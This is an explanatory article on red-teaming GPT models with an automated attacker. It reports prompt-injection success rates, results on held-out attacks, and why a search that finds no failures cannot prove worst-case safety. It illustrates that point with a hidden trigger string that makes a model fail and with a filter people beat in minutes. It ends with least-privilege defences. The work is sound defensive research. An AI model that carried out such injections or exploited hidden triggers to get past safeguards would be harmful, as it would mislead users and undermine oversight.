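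### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates for direct and indirect injections against Sol, one of the model's three versions. The other results come from OpenAI and are for GPT-5.6.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | About 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
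| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | 3.77% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red attacking the contest scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Strong attacks, task collections and a whole field of work that OpenAI kept out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| Attacks that people had written for the contest | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after a person corrected one grading error |

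To test the model on strong attacks, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out of training one collection of tasks from each area, and all the tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 still resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, so the benefit of the training extended beyond the examples it used.

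The improvement was uneven. In the test where the model did worst, nearly half of the attacks still worked. Some of those successes may be grading errors or ambiguous cases, which the researchers say can keep any model from a perfect score. The strong attacks were also deliberately chosen to be hard, so the result doesn't predict how often a typical attack would succeed. But a real attacker would also choose the attacks that work best.

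GPT-5.6's perfect score on human attacks is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because people wrote the attacks before the model existed and could not adapt them to it. The retrained versions of KataGo also beat the attacks already known.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because successive GPT models differ in many other ways. One family of direct attacks worked about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and about 4% against GPT-5.6, but earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train the models in between. A smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence. Defenders trained against an attacker that was learning at the same time improved faster and became more robust to unfamiliar direct injections than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

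OpenAI reports that ordinary capabilities were unaffected, and it tested whether the model had begun to refuse legitimate requests. The assumption that training preserves ordinary performance therefore looks sounder here than it did for image classifiers trained against pixel changes. A chatbot can usually ignore a planted instruction without becoming worse at its job, but some of the small differences an image classifier learns to ignore may matter for classification.

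Resistance to injections did not clearly bring resistance to other attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the versions released in ChatGPT that August, tested them against attackers that spend a whole conversation trying to extract harmful help. The new versions did about as well as their recent predecessors. This may be because GPT-Red had received less training on such conversations. The evidence is weak, since OpenAI ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings and described the results as provisional.

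### What happened with GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a model trained with a continuation of the same approach. In GPT-Red's tests, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate per attempt fell by a factor of about 18 within two months. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

The card also has better evidence about unfamiliar attackers. In the tests with fixed attempts to extract harmful help, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused at high rates. In the whole-conversation tests, all the attackers were new and quite different from those used in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. These tests come closer than the Go or story experiments to showing whether a repair also works against new attacks. In those experiments,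 the defended systems had little success against attackers trained or paid to find something new.

For those conversations, OpenAI reports a worst-case score that depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The model passes only if it withstands all of them. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 19% over 100 attempts and 88% over 1,000. At the older rate of 3.77%, it would be 98% over 100 attempts.

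Real attempts are seldom independent, and an average failure rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A rate of about 0.2% could mean that the model fails once in 500 attempts at every scenario, or that it always fails in one scenario out of 500 and never in the rest. In the second case, an attacker who found that scenario would succeed on the first attempt, while repeated attempts at any other scenario would never succeed.

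### What a failed search shows

As models improve, more searches will end without finding anything. To see what that would establish, write p(x) for the probability that the model fails on input x. A developer might want to know either of two quantities:

- the average of p(x) over the inputs that a particular attacker generates
- the maximum of p(x) over all valid inputs.

A search that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the average failure rate, by the rule already applied to DeepMind's 500,000 questions. If the average rate were q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts would be (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 3/n, that chance is about e⁻³, or 5%. So after n attempts with no failures, the developer can be about 95% confident that the average rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 attempts, that limit is 0.03%.

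Even this limited result holds only if the judge missed no failures and the attempts are fresh. If the developer has already trained the model on the same inputs, its success on them is little evidence of how it will handle others. The attempts must also be independent and come from an attacker that stays the same. GPT-Red revises each attack based on how the last one failed, so its attempts against one scenario are not independent, and the formula applies more naturally to whole scenarios than to single queries.

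A model's maximum failure rate can be 100% even when its average failure rate is practically zero. For example, a model might behave perfectly unless the prompt contains one particular string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so a tester who tried a billion random ones every second for a year would have about one chance in 630 billion of finding it. But anyone who knew the string could make the model fail at the first attempt.

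The Go experiments produced a less extreme case than the made-up string. After nine rounds of retraining, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. Those results were good evidence about those attackers, but they didn't predict that a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, would win 81% of the time at 512 continuations.

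One confirmed failure is enough to prove that a model's worst case is bad. Proving by search that the worst case is good would require testing every valid input, which is impossible for photographs, conversations or games of Go. In its card for Astra, OpenAI similarly notes that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

A failed search can measure how much effort an attack takes. Tseng and colleagues include this effort in their definition of robustness, measuring it as the computing power needed to train a winning attacker. Ziegler and colleagues measured it in minutes. Increasing the effort is a sensible goal when attackers have limited time or money, and the defences in both studies did so. But each measurement applies to only one method of attack. Workers needed 44 minutes on average to beat the final story filter by hand and 26 minutes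 to beat the same filter with the tool, and someone with a better tool might need far less time.

Certified defences cover only small changes to a known input, and nobody has a comparable proof for everything a user might type or an agent might read. Where a single failure would be unacceptable, a developer can instead limit what the model can do. For example, an attacker can't get a password from an agent that has never had access to it. TechRepublic recommends giving agents only the access a task requires, having ordinary program code check each action against the user's permissions, and requiring a person to approve payments and data exports.
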